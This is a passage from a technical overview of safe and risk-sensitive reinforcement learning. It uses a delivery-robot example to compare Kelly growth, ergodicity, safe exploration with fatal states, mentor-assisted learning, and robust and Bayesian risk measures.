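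A third approach has the agent face the same choice many times within each training run, without changing the rewards or the value function. In the overview's example, the agent chooses between a safe multiplier on its wealth and a risky one with an unknown probability p of a loss. If the safe choice leaves wealth unchanged and the risky one multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6, an agent that maximizes expected wealth takes the risk whenever p is below 56%, while an agent that maximizes growth takes it only when p is below 44%.

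Agents trained on single choices switched at the point that expected value predicts, and longer training runs moved the switch toward the growth-rate point. According to the overview, this happens because enormous wins become so rare over long runs that agents hardly ever see them. The protection therefore depends on limited experience, since an agent trained on vastly more runs would again see these wins and could learn to gamble.

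### When failure is an accident

For the delivery robot, the long-run average reward along a single run is 0 points per trip on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. This correctly ranks the safe route higher, but average-reward learning already does the same, so averaging along a single run adds no protection here.

Taking the logarithm of the robot's accumulated points doesn't help either. The logarithm protects a gambler because ruin leaves the gambler with zero wealth, but a destroyed robot keeps the points it has earned. If the robot maximizes the expected logarithm of its total over 1,000 trips, it has about 79,000 points when the last 11 trips begin. Those trips can change the total by only about 1%, and over such a small range the logarithm is nearly a straight line. The robot therefore takes the direct route on all 11, exactly as a risk-neutral robot does.

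Baumann and colleagues cite absorbing states as a cause of non-ergodic rewards. But they prove that rewards in a finite problem are ergodic in the long run if the agent always ends up in a single set of states and doesn't get trapped in a cycle. The robot on the direct route meets this condition because it always ends up destroyed. Its expected reward on trip t and its average reward over one run both fall toward 0 as t grows. These averages agree in the limit, so a designer who tested for long-run ergodicity would not detect the route's danger.

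If every route carries some hazard, the criterion can't rank them. With hazards of 1% and 0.1%, the long-run average is 0 on both routes, although the robot lasts ten times as long on the second. The same thing happens if a casino has a one-in-a-million chance of confiscating all of the agent's money each round, whatever the stake. The expected log growth is then minus infinity for every stake, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 20% stake to a 50% one. The designer could tell it to maximize growth for as long as it survives, which restores the Kelly stake. But if larger stakes also made confiscation more likely, the designer would have to decide how much survival is worth, which the growth rate doesn't determine.

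Another difficulty is that an agent that might not survive has no single long-run average. A robot that makes 20 risky moves to richer districts has a 12% chance of averaging about 6,900 points per trip and an 88% chance of averaging 0. Average-reward learning takes the expected value and so favors all 20 moves. If the designer ranks policies by the median run, the robot makes six moves, because its chance of surviving all seven would be below 50%. It is then destroyed in 47% of runs.

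Sheng and Baumann's theory excludes these cases because it assumes an irreducible chain, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A destroyed robot would have to be able to work again. In their growth formula, a robot on the direct route would spend all its long-run time in the destroyed state. Their test tasks include crashes and falls, but each one ends the episode and training starts again.

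### Losing half on the way up

A Kelly bettor is certain to grow rich eventually, but it may lose much of its wealth W first. In the 60% bet with a 20% stake, a win multiplies 1/W by 1/1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 1/0.8. The average factor is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so the expected value of 1/W never changes. The argument behind the exponential ruin bound then shows that the bettor's chance of ever falling to a fraction x of its starting wealth is at most x.

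In Thorp's continuous model, where the agent makes very many tiny bets, the chance is exactly x. A Kelly bettor therefore has a 50% chance of halving its wealth at some time and a 10% chance of losing 90% of it. Many gamblers and investors stake only a fraction c of the Kelly amount for this reason. Combining two of Thorp's formulas gives the probability that such an agent ever falls to a fraction x of its starting wealth:

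x^(2/c − 1)

Its growth rate is c(2 − c) times the maximum.

| Fraction of the Kelly stake (c) | Growth rate, relative to the maximum | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Staking half the Kelly amount reduces an agent's growth rate by a quarter and cuts the chance that its capital will halve from 50% to 12.5%. The growth rate falls by the same amount if the agent stakes one and a half times the Kelly amount, but the chance of halving rises to 79%.

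These probabilities are for a fall from the starting wealth. If the agent bets any constant fraction of the Kelly stake, its wealth is certain to fall eventually to half of its highest level so far, because the agent keeps reaching new peaks and has the same chance of halving after each one. If investors would close a company after a 50% decline from its peak, the company would eventually close under every such policy.

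Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, shows that a gambler can lose heavily even on a long sequence of favorable bets. In each of 1,000 simulated runs, a gambler started with 1,000 units and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. With full Kelly stakes, the median final wealth was 17,269 units, but 13% of runs ended no higher than they started, and the worst ended with 18 units. With half the Kelly stake, the median was 8,043 and the worst result was 145. But half stakes turned 1,000 units into more than 100,000 in only one run, compared with 166 runs for full stakes.

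The long run can also take decades to arrive. Thorp calculates that a full Kelly investor whose wealth grows at 10% a year needs 80 years to have a 98% chance of being ahead. By the same formula, an investor who stakes half as much in the same market needs about 36 years for the same chance.

In practice, an agent often fails well before its wealth reaches zero. A casino may require a minimum bet, and a company may need enough cash to pay its staff. Thorp notes that a minimum bet makes ordinary ruin possible again, though it is very unlikely if the minimum is small compared with the starting wealth. If the designer knows the level of wealth at which the agent fails, the agent can treat that level as a floor and apply the Kelly stake only to the wealth above it. With $100 and a floor of $50, it would stake $10 instead of $20. Its wealth then never reaches the floor, and its long-run growth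 rate is the same, though it grows more slowly at first. This works for betting losses, which the agent can limit by staking less, but not for costs it must pay whatever it does.

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, first published in 1971, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) argues that a long sequence of bets does not make the growth-maximizing strategy even approximately best for someone with different preferences. Ziemba accepts that maximizing expected log wealth is optimal only for logarithmic utility, but defends the strategy as useful in practice. Peters and other proponents of ergodicity economics reply that the growth rate doesn't depend on a taste for caution. They argue that an individual lives through only one sequence of outcomes, so the average over parallel runs is the wrong quantity to maximize. Baumann and colleagues add that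 this reasoning applies to machines, which have no psychology to explain their attitude to risk. The reply gives a good reason not to maximize expected wealth by default, but it doesn't show that every agent should maximize growth. If a gambler needs to turn $1 into $1,024 in ten even-money bets and any smaller amount is useless, the right policy is to stake everything each time, because no other policy can succeed.

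## Can an agent learn about a fatal state without entering it?

To apply any of these objectives, an agent must know at least roughly what its actions lead to, and a reinforcement learning agent usually learns this by acting. A trained policy can meet a 5% limit on ruin even if training destroyed many robots. Those losses are harmless in a simulator, but a robot that learns on the street has to be safe while it learns.

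Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know that its direct route has a 1% hazard. The chance of at least one failure in n trips is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 299. Since a failure destroys the robot, a 95% chance of exposing the hazard is also a 95% chance of losing the robot. Reaching the same probability takes 2,995 trips for a hazard of 0.1%, and about 3/h trips for a small hazard h.

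A company with many robots can learn about a fatal hazard from the robots it loses. If the direct route destroys a robot on 1% of trips and 299 robots each take it once, the company loses about three on average, and the others can switch to the safe route. A single robot can't learn this way, because for as long as it works, its own record of the direct route contains only completed trips, whether the hazard is 1% or zero.

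The robot also cannot try the route for a while and then decide whether to keep using it. If the trial goes badly, the robot cannot use the result, and if it goes well, the route looks slightly safer than before. So if the hazard is constant and one direct trip seems worthwhile to a robot with an infinite horizon, every later one will too.

### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the agent earned. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. An agent can meet this guarantee despite making serious mistakes early on, as long as it stops making them.

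This doesn't work if a mistake is permanent. A robot lost on trip 100 falls 80 points further behind on every later trip, so its regret grows in proportion to T. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that almost all exploration methods avoid the problem by assuming an ergodic MDP, which here means that some policy leads from any state to any other. (This differs from the ergodicity of rewards.) Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly.

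Other guarantees allow fatal states but reset the agent after each episode. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) study an agent that has to learn which actions are invalid and lead to an absorbing "cemetery" state. Their first algorithm optimistically treats each untried action as valid until the data rule it out. In the hardest case, only one of many first actions is valid, and any algorithm has to guess, losing a whole episode's reward with each wrong guess. In another example, the agent could take a slightly less rewarding path and test the same actions on the last step of an episode, when little reward is left to lose. The optimistic algorithm never does this, because it always ranks the next untried action highest. One of the paper's applications is engineering design, where failure only means rejecting a design, but a robot on the street can't start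 a new episode after a fatal failure.

Without resets or other information, no algorithm can guarantee good results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. However it chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of choosing wrong in at least one version of the problem.

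A weaker goal is asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever state it has reached. A destroyed robot meets this standard because no available action would earn it more reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous if the agent must achieve it in every computable environment.

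An asymptotically optimal agent must repeat every computable behavior infinitely often, provided the occasion for it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries some behavior, such as taking the direct route five times in a row, only finitely many times. Some other computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximum reward forever after one more try. Because the agent can't tell the two environments apart, it acts the same way in both and falls short of the optimum forever in the second. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which goes to zero as m grows.

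The agent avoids destruction only if opportunities for destruction stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. The proof also assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent already receiving that reward would have no reason to try anything else.

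The argument assumes that the agent treats every computable environment as possible. The conclusion doesn't follow if a designer can rule out most of them, for instance by building in the assumption that the thousandth trip down a street is much like the first. Cohen and colleagues doubt that designers can do this for advanced agents in the real world.

An agent can also give up on asymptotic optimality. In one example, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start is better than never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1%, and the agent does better to stop trying. An agent that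 reasons this way may miss a permanent improvement, but it can also leave a dangerous action untried.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about danger from someone who already knows about it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

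Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, was tested in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor, while three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

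Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided it so far. The agent maximizes

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

which is its probability of surviving all T steps. Its regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own.

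Total regret has to go to zero, which is much harder than reducing average regret. Suppose the delivery robot takes the direct route by mistake on 100 of its first 10,000 trips. Its error rate is 1%, but its chance of ruin is 63%. If it makes 1,000 such mistakes in a million trips, the error rate falls to 0.1%, but ruin is almost certain.

The agent never observes its probability of survival, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer in more than one situation, it relies on what Plaut and colleagues call the local generalization assumption. Under this assumption, if the agent takes an action in situation x that the mentor recommended in situation x′, its survival probability differs by at most L times the distance between x and x′ from what it would be if the agent did what the mentor would do in x.

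Even so, they prove that if the agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and they divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

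Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, with L = 1. The hazard of the wrong action never exceeds 0.005%. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. If it guesses wrong in half of those, its chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Suppose the mentor takes the direct route whenever the crowd is smaller than some unknown size. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because given two crowds of different sizes, no such mentor would avoid the smaller and walk through the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are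 somewhat random. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, Plaut and colleagues require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent asks the mentor at random with a small probability, and also whenever its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the agent asks is on the order of T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Both go to zero as the planned run length T increases, because the agent adjusts its caution to that length. Within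 any one run, the risk still adds up from step to step.

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so the agent isn't penalized for getting into worse situations than the mentor would have. The 2025 paper extends the result to MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is now the difference between what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and what the agent earns along its own path, so every step an agent spends in "Hell" adds to its regret. Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every hazard function satisfying local generalization also keeps the agent in states about as good as the mentor's. The agent's average regret and the fraction of steps on which it asks a question then both go to zero.

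The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls at the rate of T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a state. This is very slow when n is large. Ignoring constants, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if n were 1, and on about 53% if n were 10. With n at 10, halving that share would take about four million times as many steps.

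The mentor has to know what to do in the situation at hand. The mentor doesn't need to know the hazard or the rewards, or to be optimal, but the agent ends up only about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor always takes the direct route, the robot can copy this perfectly, have zero regret and still be lost. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest avoiding applications where no such mentor exists. The agent has to know the class of policies that the mentor's belongs to. It also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is still an open problem.

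### Safe regions and ways back

If danger increases gradually, an agent can learn about it from a distance. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover on unknown terrain. Each place has a safety score that must stay above a threshold, and the rover can take noisy measurements of the score where it stands. It knows where each move leads and how quickly the score can change with distance. If the threshold is 2, the score changes by at most 1 per meter, and the rover has confirmed a score of at least 5 at its current position, then every place less than 3 meters away is safe.

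The rover starts in an area known to be safe and enters a new place only if it can get there and back safely. For each place, it computes a range of plausible safety scores. It uses the bottom of the range to decide where it may go, and the top to decide which places are worth measuring, because a good result there could prove new ground safe. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover explores everything it can safely reach without entering an unsafe place. It never reaches safe ground that lies beyond a dangerous strip, and the method fails if the score can drop suddenly from one place to the next.

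Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if an agent that stopped following it at a random time could still return home with probability at least δ. A beginner flying a model helicopter follows a similar rule by staying low enough to land safely whenever the lesson ends.

They explain that safety in this sense is a property of policies, not of individual states or actions. The delivery robot has a 95.1% chance of getting home if it makes five direct trips and a 36.6% chance if it makes 100, even though every trip uses the same route. The return policy must also rely only on what the agent knows. For example, a valley might have one exit, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the wrong turn might be fatal. A safe way out exists, but an agent that enters without knowing which side it is on has only a 50% chance of finding it.

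Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Any policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the condition can exclude some safe policies. They also assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, which weakens the protection in the same way that discounting weakens a cost limit. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 95%, a robot that always takes a route with a 0.1% hazard counts as δ-safe, although it is certain to be lost eventually.

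Neither method helps with the direct route as described so far, because a successful trip gives no sign of danger. If the robot could measure something that usually rises before an attack, such as crowd density, it could start at the edge of the crowd and learn from there.

### When caution prevents learning

A risk-averse agent may never collect the data that would show an action to be safe. Suppose the delivery robot has γ = 0.99 and believes that the direct route has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of having a 1% hazard. Always going direct is worth 0.9 · 9,000 + 0.1 · 4,477, or about 8,548 points on average, and always taking the safe route is worth 8,000, so a risk-neutral robot goes direct.

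A robot that maximizes CVaR at α = 5% considers only the worst 5% of runs on the direct route. These runs all end within 69 trips and average about 2,200 points, so the robot takes the safe route. Trips on the safe route provide no information about the direct route, so the robot's beliefs about it never change. If the direct route is in fact safe, the robot gives up 10 points on every trip.

Data from other robots can change the robot's decision. If it learns that they have made 300 direct trips without a loss, the probability that the route is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.5%. The CVaR of going direct rises to about 8,500 points, and the robot takes the direct route. The records have to include every robot that set out, because records from only those that returned would leave out any losses.

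A simulator can also supply the missing experience, but only for dangers its designers thought to include. Even in simulation, risk aversion can hinder learning, as when CVaR training discards the successful runs or a walking robot learns to stand still to avoid a large failure penalty.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about danger

Many exploration methods are optimistic. The agent assumes that an uncertain action has the highest value consistent with its data, so it tries the action and learns the result. If failure counts only as lost return, the agent is also optimistic about survival. A constrained MDP separates reward from danger, so the agent can be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger.

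*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious policy, learned from a simulator or past data, to keep an agent's total safety cost within a limit as it explores. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the agent switches to the cautious policy. Otherwise, it seeks out parts of the environment that its model predicts poorly.

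Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit if the noise is Gaussian and the costs and dynamics change gradually. A sudden, rare failure like the delivery robot's doesn't fit these assumptions. With a limit of 0.05 and destruction as the only cost, the rule would allow every direct trip, because a surviving robot has no recorded cost. As with other methods that track past costs, the designer would have to estimate each trip's hazard and count that instead.

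An agent that is optimistic about reward may also fail to enlarge the set of actions it knows to be safe. If the robot always takes the most rewarding route among those it has proved safe, it may never make the measurements that would prove a better one safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring a minimum amount of exploration. The agent samples many possible models of the environment. In each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay safely within the cost limit in every sampled model and pass through enough states where its predictions are uncertain. When no safe policy passes through enough of these states, it stops exploring.

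They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning keeps the expected cost within the limit. The agent also finishes after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. The guarantee requires:

- Gaussian noise in the transitions
- a starting model with a known limit on its error, along with technical conditions on smoothness
- at least one policy that meets the cost limit with room to spare in every model the agent initially considers possible
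- enough sampled models that at least one is close to the truth
- a reset at the start of each episode

The agent's policy is also "nearly optimal" only compared with policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe changes. It can't reach other safe policies, much as the rover can't reach safe ground beyond a dangerous strip. The theory can also require an enormous number of sampled models, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

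In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, their agent met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that relied on a single average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. They also trained a small race car to drive around a stack of tires, starting from recorded drives. The car improved on its initial policy and kept the cost, measured as the energy lost in collisions, within the limit. It could hit the tires and drive again, so the test did not involve irreversible failure.

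## What happens when the agent underestimates the hazard?

A robot can start work with the wrong hazard estimate because its designers guessed or because their records were too short. It takes about 300 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% hazard even once. Suppose the delivery robot estimates that the direct route destroys it on 0.1% of trips, when the true figure is 1%. A risk-neutral robot with γ = 0.99 calculates an expected return of 8,181 points from always going direct and 8,000 from the safe route, so it goes direct. It earns 4,477 points on average and lasts about 100 trips, instead of the 1,000 implied by its estimate.

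Enough risk aversion can make up for underestimating the hazard. The table shows how risk-averse the robot must be to choose the safe route for a single trip.

| Estimated hazard | CVaR: α below | EVaR: α below | Exponential utility: β above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.66 | 0.079 |
| 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.51 | 0.110 |

If the robot's hazard estimate were accurate, either CVaR with α = 5% or exponential utility with β = 0.05 would keep it on the safe route. With an estimate of 0.1%, it takes the direct route under both.

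CVaR favors the safe route when h/α is above 1/9, so α has to fall in proportion to the estimated hazard h. For exponential utility, the condition for a small hazard is roughly

h > exp(−80β) · (1 − exp(−10β))

The first factor shrinks exponentially as β grows, while the second changes little. The required β therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/h, by about 0.03 for each tenfold drop in the estimate. A designer who wants to allow for a tenfold underestimate has to divide α by ten but only has to raise β by about 75%.

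### Caution as pessimism about the model

Both measures can be rewritten as the agent's worst-case expected return when an adversary can alter the model's probabilities within certain limits. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the limits that correspond to each measure.

For CVaR, the adversary can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. It does the most damage by applying the full factor to the worst outcomes until the new probabilities add up to 1. This leaves only the worst fraction α of outcomes, whose mean is the CVaR. At α = 5%, the factor is 20, so the adversary raises the robot's estimated hazard from 0.1% to 2%, and the CVaR is 88.2 points.

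The CVaR is therefore a lower bound on the true expected return as long as the true hazard is at most h/α. At α = 10%, the adversary's hazard is 1%, the same as the true hazard, so the CVaR of 89.1 points equals the direct route's true average return. But this only corrects the robot's underestimate and adds no caution beyond that. To choose as it would with the right estimate and α = 5%, the robot needs α = 0.5%, because it has to multiply its estimated hazard by ten to correct the error and by another twenty to be as cautious as α = 5% would make it.

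For exponential utility, the adversary may change the probabilities by any factor but has to pay for it. The price is based on relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q · log(Q/P)

where P is the model's distribution over outcomes and Q is the adversary's. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The entropic risk measure is

ERM_β[R] = min over Q of ( E_Q[R] + (1/β) · KL(Q‖P) )

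To see why, let Q* give each outcome a probability proportional to P · exp(−βR). Substituting the definitions shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[R] + (1/β) · KL(Q‖P) = ERM_β[R] + (1/β) · KL(Q‖Q*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore the ERM, and Q* is the adversary's best choice.

At β = 0.05, the adversary raises the robot's hazard from 0.1% to 8.3%, which lowers the expected return to 82.6 points. The ERM adds 5.7 points to this for the size of the change, giving 88.3. If the designer adds a failure penalty of 100 points, the adversary raises the hazard to 93%, while the CVaR adversary would still raise it only to 2%.

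EVaR also uses relative entropy to restrict how far the adversary can shift the probabilities, but it sets a fixed limit of −log α instead of a penalty. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise the hazard from 0.1% to 53%, so the robot takes the safe route despite its wrong estimate.

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use the same formula to bound the chance of a bad run after the environment changes. Suppose no run can return more than M, and the relative entropy of the new distribution of runs from the old one is at most ε. Then the chance of a return of x or less is at most

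(M − ERM + ε/β) / (M − x)

For one direct trip at β = 0.05, ε is about 0.014 and the bound on the chance of destruction is 2.2%, while the true chance is 1%. To use the bound, a designer needs some idea of how wrong the model could be.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with a set of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set. The agent maximizes its expected return under the worst member of the set. The problem is easiest when the set is rectangular, meaning the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. The agent can then use a version of the Bellman equation that takes the worst case at every step.

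Grand-Clément explains that nested CVaR corresponds to a rectangular robust MDP, where the adversary can use the full factor of 1/α at every step. For static CVaR, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the product of the adversary's factors over the whole run can't exceed 1/α. The adversary's options at each step therefore depend on what it did earlier, which typically makes the problem hard to solve.

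Exponential utility leads to a "soft" robust MDP, which penalizes the adversary for changing the transition model instead of confining it to an uncertainty set. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) proves a general equivalence of this kind and recommends the soft version when a designer can't specify the set. Relative entropy adds up over the steps of a run, so the penalty can be applied at each step. This is another way to see why undiscounted exponential utility has its own Bellman equation.

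When one failure is enough for ruin, a single budget can be slightly more conservative than a rectangular set, although Chow and colleagues describe it as much less conservative because the worst can't happen at every step. Suppose the robot makes ten direct trips with an estimated hazard of 0.1% and α = 5%. The rectangular adversary raises the hazard to 2% per trip, which gives an 18.3% chance of ruin. The adversary with a single budget can raise the chance from 1.0% to 19.9%. It multiplies the probability of surviving each trip by a factor slightly below 1, which frees up budget for the trip on which the robot fails.

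### Failures the model rules out

No adversary described so far can raise the probability of a failure if the model assigns it probability zero. Multiplying zero by twenty leaves it at zero, and the relative entropy is infinite if Q gives any weight to an outcome that P excludes. If the designers left the crowd out of the model, the direct route is worth 90 points for every α and β, so making the robot more risk-averse has no effect.

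The planner in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) allows for errors in the transition probabilities but, by design, never considers a next state that its model excludes. In the tests with a wrong model, the researchers made the uncertainty set large enough to contain the true probabilities, which requires knowing roughly how wrong the model is.

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, replace relative entropy with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability the adversary moves and how far. The adversary can then move probability to an outcome that had zero probability, although doing so adds a lot to the distance. In a numerical example, they gave a disaster zero probability and increased its loss from 50 to 1,000. The EVaR of the loss didn't change, while their measure rose by 807.5. That increase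 implies that the adversary gave the disaster a probability of about 85%.

An adversary that can reach every failure doesn't necessarily make the agent choose more safely. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can sprint across a bridge, which earns about 100 points if the bridge is safe and loses about 1,000 if it isn't, or crawl across for a certain 80. The adversary's budget depends on how uncertain the agent is about the bridge. The agent starts to sprint once it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is safe, the same point at which a risk-neutral agent would switch. Changing the scale of the budget doesn't move this threshold, because the adversary lowers the value of both options by the same amount.

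Adding the same margin of error to every route's hazard can harm the delivery robot. Suppose the robot doesn't discount and correctly estimates the hazard as 1% on the direct route and 0% on the safe route, but adds 10 percentage points to both as a precaution. Always going direct is then worth 728 points and always taking the safe route 720, so the robot goes direct, because the extra hazard acts like a discount factor of 0.9.

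Robust policies are also hard to learn when failures lie outside the model. If the worst-case environment leads to states that the training environment rarely or never reaches, the agent can't collect the data it needs about them. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this the "curse of support shift" and gives an example in which any algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

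### Uncertainty about the model

Suppose 1,000 robots each make one direct trip. If the designers know that the hazard is 0.1%, they should expect to lose about one robot. If they think there is a 10% chance that the hazard is 1% and a 90% chance that it is zero, the average hazard is still 0.1%, but they should expect to lose either about ten robots or none. Rigter calls chance in the world aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance about the model epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. He notes that the usual robust MDP guards against epistemic uncertainty but is risk-neutral toward aleatoric uncertainty, because it averages over outcomes within each model.

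Rigter's agent keeps a probability for each possible model, updates these probabilities from experience, and maximizes the CVaR of the whole return. The adversary can distort both the agent's belief about which model is true and the probabilities of chance events within each model. At α = 5%, it can turn a 10% belief that the route is dangerous into certainty.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a risk measure to uncertainty about the model's parameters. Their agent tends to underestimate the true value function. The underestimate grows with risk aversion and shrinks as the agent collects data. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one risk measure for randomness and another for uncertainty about the model, so a designer can set them separately. All of these methods start from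 a prior belief, and if that prior gives a danger zero probability, the agent will ignore the danger however risk-averse it is.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) needs no prior because it uses a credal set, which contains every probability that fits the data nearly as well as the best estimate does. If the records contain k direct trips and no losses, they are (1 − p)^k times as likely under a hazard of p as under a hazard of zero. With a cutoff of 5%, 100 such trips leave any hazard up to about 3% plausible. A robot using the top of this range and CVaR at α = 5% would take the safe route for its next trip, and would go direct only once the records contained about 540 direct trips without a loss. The safe route has its own record, so a route that many robots have used gets a smaller margin than an unfamiliar one.

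In a simulated driving experiment, the short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. The agents planned from a fixed dataset with a limited number of observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximized expected reward always took the short route, which is better on average. A second agent applied conditional value at risk (CVaR), which measures the average of the worst outcomes, to its best estimates of the probabilities. It also took the short route whenever the data contained no crash, because it then estimated the chance of a crash as zero. A third agent applied CVaR to a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are plausible given the data, and never crashed, however few observations it had.

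### Tests in changed environments

*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) tests whether exponential utility helps when the environment changes after training. The agent has 200 steps on a 5 × 5 grid to collect items and deliver them to a fixed target. It earns 15 points for each delivery and loses 1 for each move, and items disappear after ten steps. The agent trained with one spatial distribution of items and was then tested on that one and eleven others.

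The researchers measured each agent's improvement over a simple greedy rule as a percentage of the improvement by a risk-neutral agent trained on the new distribution. A risk-neutral agent trained on the original distribution achieved 20%. The risk-averse agent reached 53% at β = 2, but larger values of β made training unstable and eventually ruined performance. Rewarding random behavior during training did better, reaching 60%, as did placing at least 40% of the training items at random locations, which reached about 60% to 80%.

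These results provide little evidence about underestimated hazards. The task has no fatal state, and the researchers trained each agent three times and kept the best version, which favors methods with unstable training. The practical algorithm also departs from the theory by taking the exponential average only over the agent's next actions and averaging over next states in the ordinary way. The adversary can therefore distort only the agent's actions, so pessimism about the transition probabilities did not cause the improvement. If the policy is deterministic, the adversary has no effect.

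Later methods try to estimate the exponential average more reliably. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) adds ways to stabilize the estimates and learns risk-averse policies with high returns in continuous control tasks. Jonnalagadda and colleagues use a bound that would be exact only if their learned transition model matched the adversary's distribution Q*, but they fit the model to observed transitions.

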